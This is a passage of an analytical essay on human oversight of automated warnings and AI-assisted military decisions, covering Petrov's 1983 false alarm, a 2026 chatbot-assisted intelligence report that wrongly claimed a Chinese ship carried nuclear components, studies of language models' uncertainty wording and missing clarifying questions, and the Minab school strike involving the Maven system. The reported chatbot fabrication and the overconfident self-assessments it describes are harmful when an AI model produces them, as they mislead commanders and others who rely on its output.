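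### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The display showed a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The usual explanation for the false warning is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

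In interviews many years later, Petrov gave two main reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He also knew the satellite system was new and thought it had gone into service before it was ready. Soviet ground radars couldn't confirm or rule out a launch until the missiles rose above the horizon, many minutes later, so he had to decide before the best independent check was available. He said afterwards that he had never been certain.

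Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. By Petrov's own account, he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. If that is right, he told his superiors that he thought the warning was wrong, which the captain of Sides failed to do in 1988. Without the call, they would have had only the computer's warning.

The incident became public in the 1990s, when a retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, described it. His account makes it reasonably certain that the false alarm happened. The evidence for Petrov's reasoning is weaker, because it comes mainly from Petrov, who was recalling a few frightening minutes long afterwards, when he already knew that he had been right. Brown also had an interest in the story, but he wrote his memos within weeks of the events.

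Petrov's doubts depended on what he happened to know. An officer who had learned to trust the computer and report what it showed might have passed the warning on without breaking any rule. Petrov's reasoning that five missiles were too few for a real attack was also an unsafe test. It would have wrongly dismissed a small first salvo aimed at the Soviet leadership, and it would not have helped NORAD's staff in 1979, whose screens showed about as many missiles as they would expect in a real attack.

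### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machine's error, and that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war. GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

People were also in the loop on Vincennes, and in the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. Unlike those crews, the American warning officers had direct sensor data, could ask colleagues at three other posts, and could respond without doing anything irreversible. SAC could start its bombers' engines and shut them down again half an hour later, whereas the Patriot crew could only fire or wait for what looked like a missile to hit them. Keating makes the same objection to relying on a human safeguard, and his main example is an AI-assisted intelligence report on a Chinese ship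 in 2026.

The timing was lucky too. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. A coincidence with a missile test was plausible. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one at first appeared to be heading for the United States. Had the chip failed that day, the sensors would have shown real launches, and officers would have lost their best reason for disbelieving the screens. In the late 1970s, American planners also adopted an option to launch while an attack was still on its way. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, believed this weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

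Nobody can work out from these cases how often people catch such errors. Every known false nuclear warning ended without a launch, but one that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to report it. The record of caught errors is also incomplete. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. A six-second false alert on 28 May 1980, in which the alternate centre's screen showed 9,000 missiles, stayed out of the public record until 2012. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring and that NORAD's computers still didn't process data in the same way as the other commands' computers.

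## An AI-assisted intelligence report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that was wrong about the ship's cargo. Military aircraft were in the air by the time officials found the error. A chatbot had helped to write the report, and the commanders apparently didn't know this. The officers who caught the false nuclear warnings, by contrast, knew they were looking at a computer's output and had other sensors to compare it with.

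Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The other press accounts retell theirs, so a detail that appears in many newspapers still comes only from CNN's report.

### From a manifest to a boarding party

The ship was passing through the Middle East. US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence about its manifest, or cargo list. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

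Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already flying. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and learned that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that officials halted the operation before anything happened on the water and that the ship sailed on.

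All of CNN's sources are unnamed, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official thought the distinction between commercial and government tools hardly mattered, because the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

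Four people agree on the central event, which is fairly good evidence that it happened. The claim that it "almost started a war" is weaker because it is one source's guess about how China would have reacted. Three senior Democratic senators later asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have full access to investigate. But Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter relied on public reports and established nothing independently.

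Accounts of the incident already differ. In The Indian Express, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of secret and public material, while in most other accounts the chatbot combined the two. The summary in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the misidentification on the analyst. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to nuclear arms instead of components. Only The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake.

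To understand what went wrong, it helps to know whether the analyst or the chatbot combined the material. An analyst who had chosen the documents herself would know what was in them and could notice that none mentioned nuclear components. If the chatbot had retrieved them, she might not know which ones it had used.

### What passed at each handoff

The finding went through at least six handoffs, and the public account has gaps at every one.

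| Handoff | What passed | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst to chatbot | A question about the manifest | How the analyst worded it |
| Chatbot to analyst | A conclusion about the cargo | Whether the answer cited sources or expressed doubt |
| Analyst to AI tool and back | The conclusion, which came back as a standard report | Whether any qualification disappeared on the way |
| Analyst to commanders | The finding, in a familiar format | Whether anyone reviewed it first, and whether it gave a probability |
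| Commanders to boarding team and aircrews | Orders to prepare | How long they had, and whether anyone asked about the evidence |
| Officials to the underlying intelligence | A second look | Who asked for it, and why |

The trouble may have started with the question the analyst asked. Suppose, as an invented example, that the manifest listed vacuum pumps and the analyst asked whether such pumps could be used to enrich uranium. The model would be correct to say yes, but that answer can leave her believing that it has also told her whether this ship is supplying a weapons programme, which a list of pumps can't show.

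Public records and intercepted messages have different weaknesses, and an analyst who reads them separately can weigh one against the other. When a chatbot merges them into a paragraph, as it did here, she can't tell which sentences came from an intercept, which from a website, and which from neither, unless the chatbot lists its sources and she looks them up.

Using AI again for the formatting didn't test the finding, because the tool's task was to fit the conclusion into a template. The formatting may also have removed signs of where the conclusion came from. A reader who sees a chat window, with a question, an answer and perhaps some hedging, knows they are reading a chatbot's answer, but the same conclusion in the usual report layout looks like any other report.

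Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable. This was reasonable, because in the past a document with that layout normally meant that an analyst had read the evidence, weighed it and written down her judgement. This time the layout was the same but the work behind it was different, and readers had no way to see this. Similarly, track number 4474 on Vincennes still looked like a valid label after it had moved to another aircraft.

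The published account doesn't indicate that the report expressed any uncertainty, but the report may have included a caveat that CNN's sources didn't mention or that a hurried reader skipped. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says officials treated the report as regular intelligence. Their preparations got as far as putting aircraft in the air.

Keating thinks the episode looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That may well describe the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without enough checking, but not the commanders, who didn't know a chatbot was involved. They trusted a colleague's report, much as the air-defence adviser on Vincennes trusted a shouted altitude that he had "no reason to doubt". Training commanders to be sceptical of AI output would not have helped unless somebody had also told them that this was AI output.

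The boarding team and the aircrews were even further from the evidence. They had only orders, and an order to prepare for a boarding suggests that someone senior has already looked into the matter. As with the "F-14" tag in 1988, a growing number of people believed the same thing based on one reading.

The commanders probably had more time to check than in any of the earlier cases. A cargo ship making 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so they likely had hours at least, though a nearby port could have set a tighter deadline. The check that finally worked was asking what the finding was based on, which somebody could have done before the aircraft took off.

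### "Serious possibility"

Even if the report had expressed doubt, its readers might not have understood how much. Intelligence agencies have known about this problem since 1951, when a US National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the CIA office responsible for the estimate, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

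Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. They had discussed the wording and agreed on it, and their disagreement about the odds emerged only when he asked. A read-back would not have revealed it, because they would all have repeated the same words.

Kent tried to solve this problem by attaching numbers to the words. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reproduces part of his scale, on which "almost certain" means 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" means 75%, give or take about 12. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, and agencies took decades to adopt a common scale.

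The 2015 edition of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US standard for analytic writing, has such a scale. The right-hand column of the table shows how respondents to a 2015 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider interpreted the same or similar phrases. The medians come from *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | Survey median |
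|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | "Almost no chance": 2% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | "Highly unlikely": 5% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | "Unlikely": 20%; "improbable": 10% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | "About even": 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Both: 70% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | "Highly likely": 90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | "Almost certain": 95% |

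The survey's results match the standard on the top half of the scale, but less closely near the bottom. An analyst may correctly write "improbable" about something she puts at 40%, and an ordinary reader will take her to mean about 10%. The standard defines what the analyst means, but it can ensure that readers understand her only if they have learned the same table, and a commander at sea may not have.

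ICD 203 also bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. NORAD's "high confidence" in 1979 was open to the same confusion. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from judgement. A report on the Chinese ship that did both might have exposed the weakness of the finding. But it isn't clear that ICD 203 applied, because it covers analysis, not every message that passes on raw information, and press accounts call the document both a report and an assessment.

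### What models and people mean by "possible"

People and language models differ most on the word "possible", which has no entry in ICD 203. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number between 0 and 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and each answered every question ten times. The researchers compared the answers with an older analysis that pooled 20 studies of how people read the same words.

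On the whole the models did well. They put the words in the same order as people do, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But their average for "possible" was about 51, compared with about 37 for people. The human average may describe few readers, because people split into two groups. Some put "possible" near zero, meaning only that the thing could happen, and others put it near 50.

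In a report about cargo, "possibly" is the most worrying word to interpret differently. "The ship is possibly carrying components" could mean that nothing rules it out, or that the odds are about even. A commander might reasonably ignore the first but would be foolish to ignore the second.

The models also gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The researchers show one effect of this by adding the numbers for opposite terms, which would sum to 100 if the terms were exact complements. For "likely" and "unlikely", people's averages sum to 85 and the models' to about 96. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums are 84 and about 91. The models' numbers for opposites are therefore closer to symmetric, while people give the negative words lower numbers than symmetry would suggest.

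The results reported by Petridis and colleagues are less clear than their abstract, which describes a systematic upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely". Positive words moved up too, and under the plain prompt the gap for negative words was larger by only about two percentage points on average, with a median of less than one. When the researchers asked for explanations, the difference was no longer significant, and they call it suggestive.

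Asking for an explanation also made each model's answers more consistent from one attempt to the next, but it increased the differences between models. An analyst who asks a chatbot the same question several times and keeps getting the same number still doesn't know whether the command receiving her report, perhaps using a different chatbot to summarise it, will read the word as she does.

The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number and asked for a word, then in a separate exchange gave it that word and asked for a number. The leading models returned roughly the original number. A few models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

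These tests presented the words without any context, such as a ship or a war, which makes the results cleaner but less realistic. An earlier study by Belem and colleagues, which the paper summarises, put the words into statements. Models gave the same expression a higher number when they judged the statement true than when they judged it false. People do this too, but much less. If this holds for intelligence summaries, the level of doubt a model assigns to "unlikely" could depend on whether the claim fits what the model learned in training.

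### When a model describes its own doubts

A model can interpret "likely" correctly and still misuse the word when describing its own answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models use such words for their own answers. From research in psychology and decision science, they compiled 115 uncertainty phrases, each with a numerical confidence level based on human ratings (336 per phrase on average). They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both older models, answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and everyday physics and attach such phrases to their answers. They used the confidence levels to check whether the models had expressed more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

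In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the model's phrases predicted its mistakes better than chance, so a person who reads them in the ordinary way learns something. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's phrases predicted its mistakes better than two standard technical measures. One uses the probabilities the model computes for each word of its answer, and the other asks the same question repeatedly and checks whether the answers agree.

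In the eighth combination, GPT-4o on school arithmetic problems, the model tended to sound surer when it was wrong, so the ordinary reading did worse than chance. GPT-4o gets most such problems right, so this result is probably based on few errors. Across wider tests, the human reading of the phrases did worse than the best technical measures. Smaller models used a narrower range of phrases and tended to be overconfident.

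Duan and colleagues report that models differ substantially from people, while Petridis and colleagues find that models follow people closely. The two results are compatible because one concerns how a model uses these words about its own answers, and the other concerns the numbers it gives when asked what the words mean. In both studies, models treated "possible" as expressing less doubt than people did.

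Duan and colleagues also propose a fix: a separate table for each model that assigns each phrase a value. They choose the values so that the average value in an answer best predicts whether the answer is right. They give similar phrases similar values, which helps with rare phrases. With these tables, a single answer predicted errors about as well as methods that ask the model many times.

The method is a good idea but would be hard to apply to the Chinese ship. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, and intelligence agencies often never learn whether a judgement was right. An agency would have to record what its chatbot said about hundreds of cargoes and what inspectors later found, then do it again for each new model.

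### How sure the reader becomes

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) measures how confident people feel after reading a model's answer. Participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which ordinary users don't see. The questions were multiple-choice or short-answer, and the models included GPT-4o.

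People overestimated how often the models were right, and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence scores were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people overestimated the models less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The internal scores therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their usual explanations did not convey.

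When the analyst had AI turn the chatbot's finding into a full report, the text presumably became longer and better organised, but the evidence stayed the same. If commanders respond to length as the participants did, the presentation alone would have made them more confident in the finding. However, the participants were judging quiz-style questions with nothing at stake. Professional readers of intelligence may be more sceptical, or they may be more easily persuaded because they have spent years learning to rely on the report format.

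Asking the model how sure it is doesn't reliably solve this. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Tanneru and colleagues, who found that models gave confidence scores close to the maximum whether or not the answer was right. A later review by Steyvers and Peters similarly found that models' stated confidence is less reliable than the confidence researchers can recover from their internal probabilities, and more often too high.

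### Questions that models seldom ask

The analyst's query about the manifest clearly called for a clarifying question. A human cargo specialist might have asked, "Do you want to know what these parts can be used for, or whether anything shows they're for a weapon?"

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2024) measured how often models use grounding acts. The researchers took transcripts of people teaching, persuading and giving emotional support, had a model write one side's next turn at each point, and compared its turns with what the person had said. The models' turns were about three-quarters less likely to contain a grounding act. The researchers traced part of the gap to training on human preferences, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they like. More of this training reduced the number of grounding acts. Raters may prefer answers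 over questions, even when a question would have been more useful.

Having a model write single turns in old transcripts is a slightly artificial test, because a person who couldn't follow someone else's conversation would also ask odd questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and colleagues studied logs of real exchanges, including two large collections of conversations between people and chatbots. The models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. When grounding failed early in a conversation, the conversation was more likely to break down later. The researchers also built a test from situations where a model should have asked something, and the leading models of the time did poorly on it.

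Newer evidence is similar but more limited. Lindley and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models sometimes failed to ask clarifying questions and were inconsistent about stating their assumptions. Some models resolved an ambiguous word but did not detect that they had interpreted the task differently from the user. That last failure would matter most for the manifest, because it could occur even if nothing in the question looked ambiguous. Lindley and colleagues give no rate to compare with the earlier figures, so it is hard to say how much the gap has narrowed.

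Users contribute to the problem too. Another 2026 study that Lindley and colleagues cite found that people seldom give models feedback and that the feedback they do give is poor.

None of these experiments used intelligence analysts, classified material or a deadline. They make it plausible that a chatbot would answer an unclear question about a manifest without asking for clarification, and that the analyst would be too confident in the answer, but they can't show that this happened.

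### Bad reports before AI

Intelligence reports were sometimes false long before chatbots existed, and a case from 1993 closely resembles the one in 2026. The United States claimed to have intelligence that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US Navy ships followed it for weeks. When inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam, they found none of the chemicals.

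Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers don't explain how uncertain their data is and may not even ask where it came from. On this view, the analyst failed at an ordinary duty, and AI was not the underlying cause. The Maritime Executive similarly notes that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work responsible for it.

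That seems right about blame, but it is less helpful to the person who receives the report. Schneider herself thinks AI makes matters worse, because it is much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing much less of where the data came from. In 1993, a colleague could have asked an officer who misread a manifest which line had worried him, but an analyst who relied on a chatbot's inference may have no line to point to.

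AI has also made the standard report format less informative. Writing a proper report used to take hours, which gave the analyst a chance to notice thin evidence and made it unlikely that anyone would write up a finding nobody believed. The Yinhe case shows that this was a weak safeguard, but it let readers infer something from the format. An AI tool can now produce the same page in a minute, so the format no longer indicates that an analyst spent time on the finding or believed it.

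Speed may matter more than either of these. Some senior intelligence officials told CNN that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Some of these officials broadly support the military's use of AI. Several sources said that younger analysts in particular tend to trust the tools without questioning them enough.

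The Pentagon made speed a policy in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The department later said that more than 1.3 million of them had used its GenAI.mil service within five months, TechRadar reports. Different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, and officials told CNN that there was no single standard for checking the tools' output.

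Suppose an analyst using AI is as likely to get a report wrong as one working by hand, but writes three times as many reports. Commanders then receive three times as many false reports, while the number of people experienced enough to catch them stays the same. AI would have to cut the error rate by two-thirds to keep the number of false reports level. It might, because a model can also search for evidence against a finding, and tired analysts working without AI can make mistakes such as misreading a manifest.

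Nobody has published figures comparing the error rates of intelligence reports written with and without AI. One of CNN's sources said that similar chatbot fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no number, and there is no public error rate for reports that analysts write without AI. The commanders' experience with the Chinese ship suggests that a finished report doesn't reliably show whether an analyst used AI, which would also make the rates hard to calculate at present.

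## Target lists and the Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US targeting records still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, managed its target list with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that includes AI. Unlike the commanders who received the false report about the Chinese ship, Centcom's staff knew they were using AI, but some of them misunderstood what it checked.

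The most detailed public account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon hasn't published its findings, which could correct any part of this account.

### From data to approval

Palantir, an American software company, makes Maven. The software draws on more than 150 data inputs to give planners a single picture. It also classifies possible targets and includes Anthropic's language model, Claude. The table combines the Bloomberg account with descriptions of the software from Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) and The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which summarises Washington Post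 and Guardian reports.

| Step | What the software reportedly does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and intelligence reports | Analysts assess sites and keep the records up to date |
| Nomination | Suggests targets and gives their coordinates | Analysts and targeting staff propose sites, often from existing lists |
| Prioritisation | Ranks targets and recommends weapons, based on stocks and past results | Planners check that the targets serve the operation's aims |
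| Review | Drafts the legal grounds for a strike | Imagery specialists, lawyers and others examine the target |
| Approval | Assembles the strike package | A commander decides whether and when to strike |

In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven, according to the officials.

A reviewer reportedly gets a recommendation with a location, a rank, a suggested weapon and a legal argument. It isn't publicly known whether the entry for Minab also showed the two dates that would have mattered most: when someone last assessed the site and when the pictures were taken.

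The language model's share of this work is unclear. The Decoder's summary of the Washington Post's reporting says "the system" suggested, located and ranked hundreds of targets. A later Decoder article, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, says Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But that is about the number of targets that US forces struck, and the earlier reports don't attribute all of them to a language model. Livingstone reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, which is a narrower job than finding targets.

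### How the school stayed on the list

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, a wall separated the school from the compound, and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

One American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to MIDB, the main database that Centcom used for targeting. The Decoder's later article describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

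Targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old that didn't show the school, according to a New York Times finding relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But the walls and the pitch are visible in the 2018 image, so pictures taken around 2019 should have shown them too. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed the changes and nobody recognised what they meant.

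Two later checks might have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom requested it. The other is a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who check who currently uses a building, map where civilians are, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams of these specialists by roughly 90%, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. No specialist looked at the Minab site, and the officials couldn't say whether a review would have raised doubts.

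### The death toll and the investigation

The sources give different figures for the number of dead.

| Source of the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, within days | 165 | "Many" |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 |
| UN communication, July | At least 168 | Not given |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |

The two most careful counts differ by one death. The prosecutor's count, reported in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), is the most detailed. It lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. The July figure came from information the UN had received and wasn't a final count, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

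By early March, a preliminary US review had found that American forces were probably responsible for the school strike. The full inquiry began that month, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

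A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days wouldn't start while the Pentagon described the inquiry as unfinished. The UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

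### Whether Maven nominated the school

It is unclear whether Maven nominated the school. The officials told Bloomberg that the site, with its old label, was "fed into Maven along with other potential targets" and was later among the targets recommended for the first day. This wording suggests that the site was already a candidate when it was entered into the software. Maven may have ranked it highly or only carried forward a choice that planners had made.

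*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) supports the idea that the site was already a candidate target. Former military officials told Albergotti that the compound was probably on a list that Centcom had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while a fixed site like this one would have come from analysts. However, the officials were describing normal practice and didn't claim to have seen the compound's entry on the list.

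Some later reports are more definite than the evidence supports. In its summary line, EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven "recommended the school site as a target", but the officials didn't specify whether the software or a person made the recommendation. House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school, and the Pentagon hasn't published an answer. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

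Knowing who or what proposed the school as a target would help in assigning responsibility, but the school would have been in danger either way. If an analyst had proposed it from the old list, reviewers would have seen the same label and probably the same pictures.

### "Once assessed as military" and "valid now"

The database listed the site as a "Revolutionary Guard facility" because an analyst had at some point assessed it as military. The site had been part of a base, but the description was no longer true, and nobody had changed it. An officer approving a strike needs to know what the site is today, and could easily read the entry as current.

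People could also interpret the absence of a warning from Maven in two ways. Some Centcom staff expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though the officials didn't know where that expectation came from. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often develop their own understanding of what such a tool does.

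| On the screen | What it recorded | What an approver could take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Revolutionary Guard facility" | Somebody had once assessed the site as military | The site is military today |
| No warning | The software had raised no objection, and may not have looked for one | The software checked the intelligence and found it sound |
| A high rank | The site would matter to the operation if the label was right | There is strong evidence about the site |
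| Precise coordinates | Where the building is | Somebody knows what the building is |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because no Centcom officer has publicly described reading the Minab entry. The exception is the misunderstanding about warnings, which comes from the officials.

That misunderstanding may have been the most damaging. An officer who believes that the software checks the age of the intelligence has a sensible reason not to check it himself. The people who maintain the database may expect reviewers to catch old entries, while the reviewers expect the software to do it. Everyone can then act reasonably, given what they believe about the others, while nobody does the necessary check of when a site was last examined.

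### How long there is to look

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An article in War on the Rocks divides the day by the number of strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. That is the right figure for a single approval post that never closes and takes the targets one at a time. With several reviewers, the average time per target is

time per target = (reviewers × hours each works) ÷ (targets × reviewers who must examine each one)

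The number of people who reviewed Centcom's targets isn't public, so every reviewer figure in the next table is an assumption. The table also assumes 1,000 targets and a 12-hour shift with no breaks.

| Assumed reviewers | One examines each target | Three examine each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | Not possible |
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 20 | 14.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |

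Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, describes about 20 people doing targeting work that once took 2,000 analysts. That comparison is a claim about the technology's efficiency, not a count of the people who reviewed the Iranian targets.

The 86-second figure probably exaggerates the pressure on the first day. Planners had chosen fixed targets in advance, and Albergotti's sources say reviewers normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Two shifts over two days would double the times in the table, and most targets would also have had earlier reviews. But the officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike had shortened the time for finalising targets. After a month, US forces had struck about 13,000 targets, or roughly 430 a day, and planners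 can't have prepared all of those as thoroughly as the first thousand.

A reviewer might have needed only five minutes to open a recent satellite image of the school and see the pitch, but one who had no reason to doubt the label might not have opened an image even with an hour. The error also remained after several reviews in the years before the war, when presumably nobody was in a hurry. Time pressure removed some of the last chances to find the error, but it can't explain why the error was still there.

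### Whether approval at this speed is a judgement

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, says AI helps his staff process large amounts of information quickly while people make the final decisions about what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. In March he said the tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call on the Minab strike. Nothing in the public record contradicts his assessment.

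A serious argument for speed is that it saves lives. Centcom's planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a missile launcher destroyed in the first hour can't be fired later. A target list prepared slowly also goes out of date, because launchers move. The argument is weaker for a fixed site such as the Minab compound, which would still have been there a week later, although the people in a real headquarters might have left by then.

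Some defenders even argue that more AI would have prevented the strike. Albergotti says software could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet for the address, and he is probably right. But Centcom already had a powerful AI system, and some of its staff wrongly believed it was doing checks like these.

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate. David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London, worries that people feel detached from the consequences of a strike when a machine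 has done the thinking.

Cooper and his critics are partly answering different questions. Cooper is addressing who has the authority to decide, while his critics are asking whether that person's decision depends on the facts about the target. If a reviewer sees the same label and the same old pictures whether the site is military or has become a school, she is equally likely to approve the entry in both cases. Her approval is then no evidence of what is at the site, however conscientious she is and however long she takes.

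If one entry in 200 on a target list were out of date in this way (an invented rate), a thousand strikes would include about five such sites, and reviewers wouldn't catch them by reading the files carefully. The number of targets that reviewers rejected before the strikes and their reasons aren't public, though both would help show how much the reviewers' judgement added. The US directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't set a minimum time or specify what information the person must have.

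The critics are right that an approval doesn't by itself show control. Their argument is weaker when they treat speed as the whole problem, because a slower approval of the same file would have had the same result. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, makes the better objection that AI that copies the existing process can repeat its errors faster. In his experience, civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

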